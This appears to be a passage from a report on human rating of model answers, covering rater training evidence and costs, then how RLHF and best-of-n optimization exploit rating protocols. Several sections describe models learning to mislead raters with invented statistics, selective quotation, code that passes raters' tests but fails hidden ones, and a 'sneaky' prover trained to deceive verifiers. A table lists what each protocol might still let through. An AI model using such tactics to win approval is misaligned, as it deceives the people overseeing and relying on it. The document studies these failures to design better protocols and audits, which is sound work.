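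### How frame-of-reference training works

Frame-of-reference training aims to give every rater the same idea of what each score means. The trainer defines the qualities that raters will score and describes what good, average and poor examples look like. Raters then score a sample case, usually on video, compare their scores with experts' and discuss the differences.

With model answers, the sample might be a well-written answer that gives the wrong date for a treaty when the user wanted only the date. Say the experts gave it 1 out of 5 for correctness. A rater who gave it 4 because the background was accurate and clear would learn that correctness depends first on the claim that answers the question.

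Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results of earlier studies of this and three other kinds of training. Performance dimension training teaches what each quality means. Behavioural observation training teaches raters to notice and remember what they saw. Rater-error training describes common biases. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, cite an effect on accuracy of d = 0.83 for frame-of-reference training and 0.77 for behavioural observation training from that analysis. Here d is the difference between trained and untrained raters' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation among raters. (It is a different quantity from d′, the measure of discernment.)

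*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a later analysis of more than four times as many studies, estimated the effect of frame-of-reference training at 0.50 standard deviations. That estimate is probably the better guide. It means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters. If untrained raters averaged 70% correct verdicts with a standard deviation of 8 points, training would add about 4 points.

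Roch and colleagues also found that one of the largest gains in accuracy from training was in Borman's differential accuracy, which reflects whether a rater puts people in the same order as the experts on each quality. That is encouraging for reward modelling, because a rater can't improve the order of answers just by becoming stricter.

### Why a list of errors is not enough

Rater-error training teaches raters about biases such as leniency and the halo effect. It can change the pattern of their scores without making them more accurate. Suppose an answer deserves 4 for correctness and 4 for style. A rater who has learned that similar scores are a symptom of the halo effect may lower one of them to 3, which makes the scores look more independent but makes one of them wrong.

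*The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* reports that error training has "virtually no effect on rating accuracy", citing three experiments from 1975 to 1984. Some results were worse, such as those in Bernardin and Pence's 1980 paper on rater training, "Creating New Response Sets and Decreasing Accuracy".

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own experiment with 85 students and 42 employees. People who had learned about rating errors knew more about them afterwards, but the group whose task scores came closest to the experts' had received all four kinds of training combined.

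A developer also can't judge training by whether it reduces these error patterns. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (Murphy and Balzer, 1989) pooled ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of rating error and measures of accuracy.

### Mixed results from clinical examinations

The evidence from medical education is less favourable. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies, most of which used frame-of-reference methods. Some found modest improvements in accuracy or agreement, while others found little change or only stricter marking. In a 1980 study from the review, two extra hours of group discussion did not significantly improve agreement between examiners. Where training helped, it seemed to help most with borderline performances. Maniar's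 *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, a randomized trial of surgical skill assessments with 47 surgeons, found no significant effect.

A smaller trial suggests that the benefit depends on who receives the training. In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 36 physical therapists to two 90-minute online sessions or to studying the scoring guide by themselves. The table shows the therapists' chance-corrected agreement with the correct scores, split by whether that agreement started below 0.6.

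| Raters | Before | Just after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, trained | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Weaker, self-study | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Stronger, trained | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Stronger, self-study | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Only the weaker raters benefited from the sessions. Across all 36 people, the change in scores did not differ significantly between the trained and self-study groups. The follow-up a month later reused three videos that everyone had already scored, two of which the trained group had discussed during the sessions. Its result shows that people remembered the training, but hardly tests whether they could apply it to new cases.

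### What carries over to model answers

An appraiser watching a video of an employee can see nearly all the evidence, but a rater of model answers often can't, because whether a claim is true depends on facts outside the answer. Training can teach raters whether to count a missing caveat as an error, but it can't supply all the facts they need to check claims, such as the date a treaty took effect.

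Frame-of-reference training should therefore help most when raters can recognize an error but apply different rules. For example, a trainer could teach the reporting rules that Beck and colleagues' crowd workers struggled with. For other facts, training would have to improve how raters choose what to look up and how they search for it.

Job appraisal studies also define accuracy as closeness to experts' scores. If the experts favor polished answers, successful training will pass that preference on to the raters. The scores used in training should therefore come from people who checked the facts without a time limit, ideally using plain versions of the answers.

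### Three short trainings that barely helped

An early attempt to train people to judge machine-written text had disappointing results. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers whether a person or a language model had written stories, news articles and recipes. Untrained workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, no better than guessing. The researchers then tested three kinds of training with GPT-3, each with 390 new participants.

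| Training before the task | Accuracy | Pay for five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $1.25 |
| Advice on which features help and which mislead | 52% | $1.25 |
| Three practice texts, each with the answer explained | 55% | $1.75 |
| Three practice pairs, one human and one machine text in each | 53% | $2.25 |

Only the practice texts significantly improved accuracy overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Clark and colleagues also tried having people rewrite the text to sound more human, but most participants dropped out.

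The practice texts changed what people paid attention to. In samples of their written reasons, the share about form, such as spelling and tone, fell from 47% to 33%, while the share about content rose from 25% to 50%. Developers would want the same shift in raters of model answers, but here accuracy rose by only five points. Confidence rose more, as the share of "definitely" verdicts went from about 50% to 65%. Raters who become more confident without becoming much more accurate may check less.

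The training was brief. The three practice texts added about three minutes, estimated from the $10 hourly rate used to set the pay. The raters were also judging a text's origin, which is little evidence of whether its claims are true.

### Practice with known answers

Feedback seems to improve raters' accuracy more than lectures do. In *Rater training*, an experiment published in the International Journal of Selection and Assessment, repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback strengthened the effect. Compared with a control group, the instruction itself improved agreement between raters but not accuracy. A thesis, *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, similarly reports that feedback without a lecture improved some types of accuracy.

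More recent work suggests that feedback also helps people detect AI text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who were told after each text whether they were right became more accurate over time, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. A comparison group received no feedback until the end. Exposure alone may not be enough. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites earlier work by Chein and colleagues in which people who had seen more mixed human and AI content online were no better at telling the two apart.

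These experiments taught people to identify the author of a text. Raters of model answers need feedback on whether an answer is right, so each practice item must have a gold label rather than a previous rater's preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of model answers after three days, and their two choices agreed only 68% of the time. Feedback based on such choices would partly teach raters to copy noise.

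### An illustrative session

The following 90-minute session for six raters is an illustration that nobody has tested.

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | The trainer defines correctness and style and shows an answer at each level of the scale. |
| 20 minutes | Raters score eight pairs in which both answers make the same claims, one in polished prose and one in plain prose. |
| 40 minutes | Raters judge ten pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, and may search the web. |
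| 20 minutes | The group discusses the items that most people missed. |

The two responses in a same-content pair should get equal correctness scores, so any gap shows a rater how much polish moved their score. The content should be correct in some pairs and incorrect in others.

Feedback on the other pairs should come right after each verdict and explain how to find the error. Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day. The polished answer is "Mercury, whose position closest to the Sun gives it the fastest rotation of any planet", and the plain one is "jupiter, bit under 10 hours". The feedback would be that Mercury has the shortest year but takes about 59 days to rotate, and that the rater can check this in seconds by searching for "rotation period".

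The polished answer must be the right one in half of the ten pairs. If it were always wrong, raters would learn from the feedback to reject polished answers. The invented approval rates below show how to detect this bias.

| Approval of | Before training | After good training | After training that teaches distrust of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished right answers | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| Plain right answers | 70% | 81% | 90% |
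| Polished wrong answers | 55% | 37% | 35% |
| Plain wrong answers | 35% | 33% | 55% |
| Discernment | 35 points | 48 points | 35 points |
| Effect of polish | +20 points | +4 points | −20 points |

The effect of polish is the average approval of polished answers minus that of plain ones. If a test contained only polished wrong answers, the drop in the false positive rate from 55% to 35% in the last column would make the training look successful, even though discernment hadn't improved.

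The developer can test whether the skill lasts by hiding new items with gold labels in the raters' normal work, one in every 20. These should be divided equally among the four kinds of answer in the table. After 800 ratings, or about a week at 20 an hour, each rater has judged 20 hidden wrong answers. If the false positive rate is 35%, its standard error is about 11 percentage points for one rater, but only about 2 points for 36 raters together if their errors are independent. The hidden items therefore measure the effect of the training more precisely than they measure any one rater's skill.

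Some raters should judge the same items without training, to control for practice. Watari and colleagues' self-study group also improved at first, and practice may explain part of the rise in unassisted accuracy between waves of the DeepMind study. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) focuses on a complementary approach, assessing annotators and motivating them to give good labels.

### Learning one model's tells

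Feedback rewards raters for using any feature that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in the practice set, including phrasing that the model behind those answers tends to produce. Suppose that 60% of that model's wrong answers contain a stock phrase, compared with 10% of its right ones. A rater who rejects every answer with the phrase and approves the rest will approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 50 points. If the next model uses the phrase in 15% of its answers, right or wrong, the same rater approves 85% of both, and discernment drops to zero.

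Clark and colleagues' untrained participants had a similar problem. Many expected machines to write badly, and one commented that AI "usually" had terrible grammar. Such cues may have helped with GPT-2, but they were useless with GPT-3. The 2025 feedback experiment used machine texts only from GPT-4o, so its success may not extend to other models either.

To test whether raters have learned only the tells of particular models, a developer can write practice items with several models and keep another model's answers for the hidden items. If accuracy improves only on the models used in practice, raters have probably learned tells. Training on one model's known weaknesses can still be worthwhile, since specific descriptions of an AI system's failures have helped people more than general warnings, but the developer needs to repeat it whenever the model changes. Habits such as identifying the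 claim that an answer depends on and looking it up should stay useful for longer.

### Spreading the cost

At $15 an hour, each rater's time in the 90-minute session costs $22.50. If a trainer earns $40 an hour and teaches six people at once, that adds $10 per rater. Preparing the 18 pairs takes half an hour per pair, which at $40 an hour costs $360, or $10 per rater if 36 raters use them. The total is $42.50 per rater.

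| Ratings completed after training | Training cost per rating | Increase over a 75-cent rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $8.50 | 1,133% |
| 100 | 43 cents | 57% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 cents | 5.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 cents | 0.6% |

Training makes little sense for crowd workers who rate five answers and leave, as Clark and colleagues' participants did. Someone who rates full-time at 20 answers an hour completes 1,000 ratings in just over six working days. If training raised that person's accuracy by 4 percentage points, they would give 40 more correct verdicts over those 1,000 ratings, at a cost of about $1.06 each.

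Hidden items cost more than the session in the long run. If one rating in 20 is of a hidden item, each useful rating costs an extra 3.9 cents, so the total cost of hidden items passes that of the session after roughly 1,100 useful ratings, not counting the work of writing new items. A developer could use them less often once results are stable and more often again when a new model arrives.

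## What happens when a model is trained against the protocol

Most experiments on rating protocols test raters on a fixed set of answers that were not optimized to pass the protocol. If only one in a thousand of these answers exploits a blind spot in the raters, the blind spot barely affects the results. But answers that exploit it score well, so training a model on the ratings makes them more common. How common depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a developer selects answers or trains the model for high ratings.

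### Raters before and after RLHF

In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured this effect with human raters. They used RLHF to train Llama 2 7B on the three-minute reading task and DeepSeek-Coder 7B on the ten-minute programming task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about similar stories and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests.

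| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. The false positive rates rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the paper's abstract writes as 24.1% and 18.3%. In relative terms, each rate rose by about 60%.

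Raters had not simply become more lenient. About half of the reading answers were right, so an equal rise in approvals of right and wrong answers would have left the error rate about the same. Raters also put in no less effort after training. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

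After training, the models' wrong answers were harder to catch. On the reading task, the trained model backed wrong choices with invented statistics or selected quotes, and contradicted itself less often. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the untrained model's program failed at least one of the rater's tests but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. Raters who write and run tests are checking content, so training can still exploit gaps in a protocol that directs raters to content.

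### A dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup probably inflated these effects. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The answering model received only the start of the story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to determine the answer. Training therefore had little way to favor correct arguments over ones that were only convincing.

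Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using Llama 3.1 and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. This second comparison is the more informative one, because the answering model was the same in both runs. (Even without the story, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original decline must have depended on something else as well.)

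The original researchers defend their setup in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They say that cutting off long inputs is common in training, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it. The second point is reasonable for a reward model, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the answering model, which could then improve only by becoming more persuasive.

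The critique weakens the reading results more than the programming ones. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut off, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how the corrected reading model would affect raters. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

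The 72% result is encouraging for protocols that give raters evidence, because training made answers more accurate when the answering model could read the story and the reward could depend on it.

### Choosing the best of n answers

A small model shows how optimization pressure can cancel a protocol's benefit. Let an answer's rating be

R = Q + bP,

where Q is its quality, P is its persuasiveness and b is how strongly persuasiveness sways raters. Q and P are independent and follow standard normal distributions, so the model's average answer scores 0 on both. The developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest rating, a method called best-of-n sampling.

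Let m be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is about 1.77 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The chosen answer then has an expected quality of

m/√(1 + b²)

and an expected persuasiveness of

bm/√(1 + b²).

| Sway of persuasiveness (b) | Answers generated (n) | Expected quality | Expected persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
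| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.45 |

A protocol that halves b makes the chosen answer less persuasive for any given n. But the developer can cancel that reduction by raising n from 16 answers to about 230. With 1,000 answers, the chosen answer is more persuasive than it was under the old protocol with 16 (1.45 against 1.25).

Quality also rises, from 1.25 to 2.90, so the extra persuasiveness isn't necessarily a bad trade. Suppose each unit of persuasiveness does as much harm as h units of quality do good, perhaps because people act on persuasive mistakes without checking them. The expected value of the chosen answer is then

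(1 − hb)m/√(1 + b²).

Stronger selection makes answers worse on balance only if hb is greater than 1. With b = 0.5, a unit of persuasiveness would have to do more than twice as much harm as a unit of quality does good. Harm that large is more likely with medical advice that the reader can't check than with a recipe.

The harm could also grow faster than persuasiveness. If an answer's value is Q − P²/2, large departures from ordinary persuasiveness are especially harmful. The average value then peaks at about 10 answers and declines when b = 1, but keeps rising past 100,000 answers when b = 0.5. Even an imperfect protocol can therefore greatly increase how much optimization is safe.

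Removing one bias from a protocol can also make another worse. Suppose tone and false plausibility each sway raters as much as quality does, with a weight of 1. The highest-rated of 16 answers then averages 1.02 on each of the three. If a neutral rewrite removes the influence of tone, quality rises to 1.25, but so does false plausibility, because raters now select on only those two.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Quality and persuasiveness may be correlated, and b may change as answers become unlike any the raters have seen. Best-of-n sampling only picks from answers the language model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can make rare answers common.

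### When more optimization lowers quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that quality can fall in practice as n grows, which never happens in the simplest version of this model. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimized answers against the smaller models.

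At first the true score rose along with the smaller model's score. With enough optimization it peaked and fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to results up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more ratings reduced the decline.

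They attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ too much from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer improves them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall, but notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how it depends on the number of ratings.

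These experiments measure the gap between a reward model and the labels it learns from. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't cover the gap between the labels and what people want, which a rating protocol is meant to narrow. For example, if raters missed omissions, a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would still reward answers with omissions.

### A trait can spread even if raters dislike it

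Training can make answers more polished even if raters don't favour polish at all. If quality and persuasiveness have a correlation of 0.5 and raters respond only to quality (b = 0), the best of 16 answers still has an expected persuasiveness of 0.5 × 1.77, or about 0.88.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this with a harmless trait. They trained a model so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. But reinforcement learning on its rankings still raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%.

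The rankings showed which answers were better but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the word as well as quality. A survey of human raters found the same pattern in their choices. In 36% of pairs, the preferred answer had the word and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in only 1.3%.

Hahm and colleagues also used four outside reward models that did not favour the word. Best-of-n sampling still made the word more common, because the answers containing it were better. When they trained a model whose answers were about equally good with and without the word, it did not become more common. They leave open whether ordinary training by itself produces such correlations between a word and answer quality.

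Neutral rewriting has a weakness, because the reward model still learns from the original answers even though raters judge the rewrites. If a model's polished answers are also more often right, the reward model can learn to reward polish even when the raters' verdicts are sound. Having the reward model score neutral rewrites too would prevent this, but it would add a rewriting step for every answer it scores. Training could still make polish more common if polish continued to accompany quality, but the reward model would no longer reward polish by itself.

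### What each protocol may leave open

The table lists what training might exploit under each protocol. These are predictions from how the protocols work, not measured effects.

| Protocol | What could still earn approval |
|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | False claims that sound plausible in plain language, and mistakes that the rewriter tends to repair |
| Masking | Invented precision, such as exact dates and percentages, along with length and flattery |
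| Separate scores | An attractive overall impression that raises every score |
| Comparing two answers | Small advantages in presentation when both answers are right or both are wrong |
| Scoring each answer alone | Presentation that lifts a doubtful answer just over the threshold for approval |
| Judging each claim | Omissions, and easy true claims that raise the average |
| Reference answers | Vague wording that seems to match, and false extras that the reference doesn't cover |
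| Source checks | Selective quotation, and sources that share the answer's mistake |
| Evidence without a verdict | False claims for which a search finds no contrary page |
| Warnings | Persuasive tactics that the warning doesn't describe |
| Rater training | Errors that were missing from the practice items |

Neutral rewriting removes a false claim's confident tone but not its plausibility. For example, if the question is why onions make people cry, many raters would find the false answer that cut onions release ammonia easier to believe than the correct one, that they release an irritating gas containing sulphur. Both claims are equally plain after rewriting, so a rater who doesn't look them up will choose whichever fits better with what they already believe. With repeated training, the model could learn which false explanations feel familiar to raters.

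Rating each claim separately can reward a model for leaving out the hardest one. Say an answer has nine easy claims that are each right 95% of the time, and one claim that settles the user's question but is right only 60% of the time. On average, 91.5% of the claims are right. Dropping the important claim raises the average to 95%, even though the answer no longer helps the user. Requiring raters to judge whether the answer addresses the question would remove that incentive, but not the incentive to drop a caveat that raters don't expect.

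Source checks may encourage selective quotation. For example, an engineer might report that a bridge is safe for cars but that lorries must not use it. A model asked whether the bridge is safe could quote "safe for cars" and conclude that it is open to traffic. A rater who searches the report for the quoted words will find them and may stop reading. Wen and colleagues provide some evidence for this prediction. They saw models support wrong answers with selected fragments of the passage, which made errors hard to catch even for raters who checked. Asking raters to read the surrounding section would help, but each rating would take longer.

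### Training on a checklist

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model against a protocol similar to claim-by-claim judgement, but with an AI judge instead of human raters. The model wrote research plans, and a frozen copy of the model checked each plan against ten requirements taken from a published paper. A requirement counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort.

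Plans grew much longer in early runs, because a longer plan can address more requirements and AI judges tend to favour length. The researchers therefore penalized any plan over 750 words. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but after about step 120 they began to diverge from those of a stronger AI judge. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker judge's scores.

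Goel and colleagues had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from the model at step 100 with the untrained model's. Three experts judged each of 100 pairs, and each judgement was allotted 45 minutes, for a total of 225 hours.

| Question | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
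| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Training on the checklist produced a real improvement, so optimizing against an imperfect protocol can still be worthwhile. But the plans also became more complicated, even though one guideline covered cost and effort. The judge's scores on that guideline rose during training while the stronger judge's fell, so adding a criterion to a rating form helps only if the rater can judge it.

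### Training a model to be easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make answers easier to check instead of changing what raters do. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. Each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones.

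People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. They became less accurate on the sneaky ones, though Kirchner and colleagues say this result came from a pilot with design flaws. Training a model to deceive a small verifier thus seems to make its errors harder for people to spot too.

For comparison, the researchers trained another model only to get the right answer. It solved more problems than the helpful prover, but its solutions became so strange that people struggled to judge them. Training can therefore make a model more accurate while making its solutions harder to check, and keeping the helpful prover's solutions checkable meant accepting lower accuracy.

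The method needs known answers, so it is hard to apply to open-ended questions. But a developer could use the sneaky role to test a rating protocol. The developer would train a model on questions with gold labels to produce wrong answers that pass the protocol, then count the training steps this takes. A protocol that takes more steps to defeat gives better protection, at least against that kind of attack.

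### A direct test with human raters

None of these researchers trained a model on human ratings from a protocol designed to hide presentation, so their results can't show how much of such a protocol's benefit would remain after training.

Developers could run a first test without reinforcement learning. They would collect ordinary ratings of a set of answers and ratings of neutral rewrites of the same answers, then train a reward model on each set of ratings. They would use each reward model to pick the best of 1, 16 and 256 answers to new questions with gold labels. Fresh raters would judge the chosen answers in their original form, as users would see them.

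If the protocol's benefit lasts, the answers chosen with its reward model should be correct more often at every n, and raters should be no worse at spotting the wrong ones. If correctness stops improving at n = 256 while raters' approval keeps rising, selection is favoring some feature other than correctness that the protocol still rewards. The developer could then check the wrong answers that raters approved for omissions and plausible errors, which would also test some of the predictions in the table.

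### Refreshing the ratings

Developers can limit over-optimization by regularly collecting ratings of the current model's answers and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final true score by

βd ln k,

where β and d play the same roles as before, although β has a different value for reinforcement learning. Going from one round to four adds about 1.39βd, and it takes another twelve rounds to add as much again. The estimate assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, which they did not test.

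Hahm and colleagues tested repeated refreshing. The word "AI" spread almost as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, then more slowly in the fourth, and the fifth round largely suppressed it. By then, both answers in most of the added comparisons contained the word, so those comparisons did not train the reward model to favour it. Answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

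Collecting new ratings under the same protocol corrects a reward model's mistakes in predicting how raters will judge answers, but not the raters' own mistakes. If raters overlook missing caveats in the first batch, they will probably overlook them in the fifth. The developer also has to change the protocol, for example by adding a question about omissions once audits show that answers have begun to leave things out.

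### Auditing with slower raters

In an audit, more careful raters judge a sample of the answers that the ordinary protocol approved. They should see the original answer, have access to sources and work without a tight time limit. The warning sign is that approval rises while correctness stays the same, as Wen and colleagues found.

If 10% of approved answers are wrong at the start of training and 20% are wrong later, two audits of about 200 answers each have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 45 minutes per answer, as in Goel and colleagues' study, each audit takes about 150 hours. That is too slow for routine rating but practical at a few points during training.

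Recchia and colleagues' 20-minute research sessions showed that extra time isn't enough by itself. Auditors also need relevant expertise, or a test on gold-labeled answers to show that they can find the errors. They should look for what the ordinary protocol is likely to miss. A claim-by-claim protocol can overlook omissions, for example, so an auditor could list what a good answer must include before reading the model's answer.

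Developers should keep audit verdicts out of the training reward, or the model will learn to exploit the auditors' weaknesses as well. Even choosing between versions of a model by their audit results applies some optimization pressure. In an audit of 200 answers with a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If a developer audits 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the lowest measured rate, that version will look about 4 points better than it is. A second audit of the chosen version, on new questions, would remove this bias.
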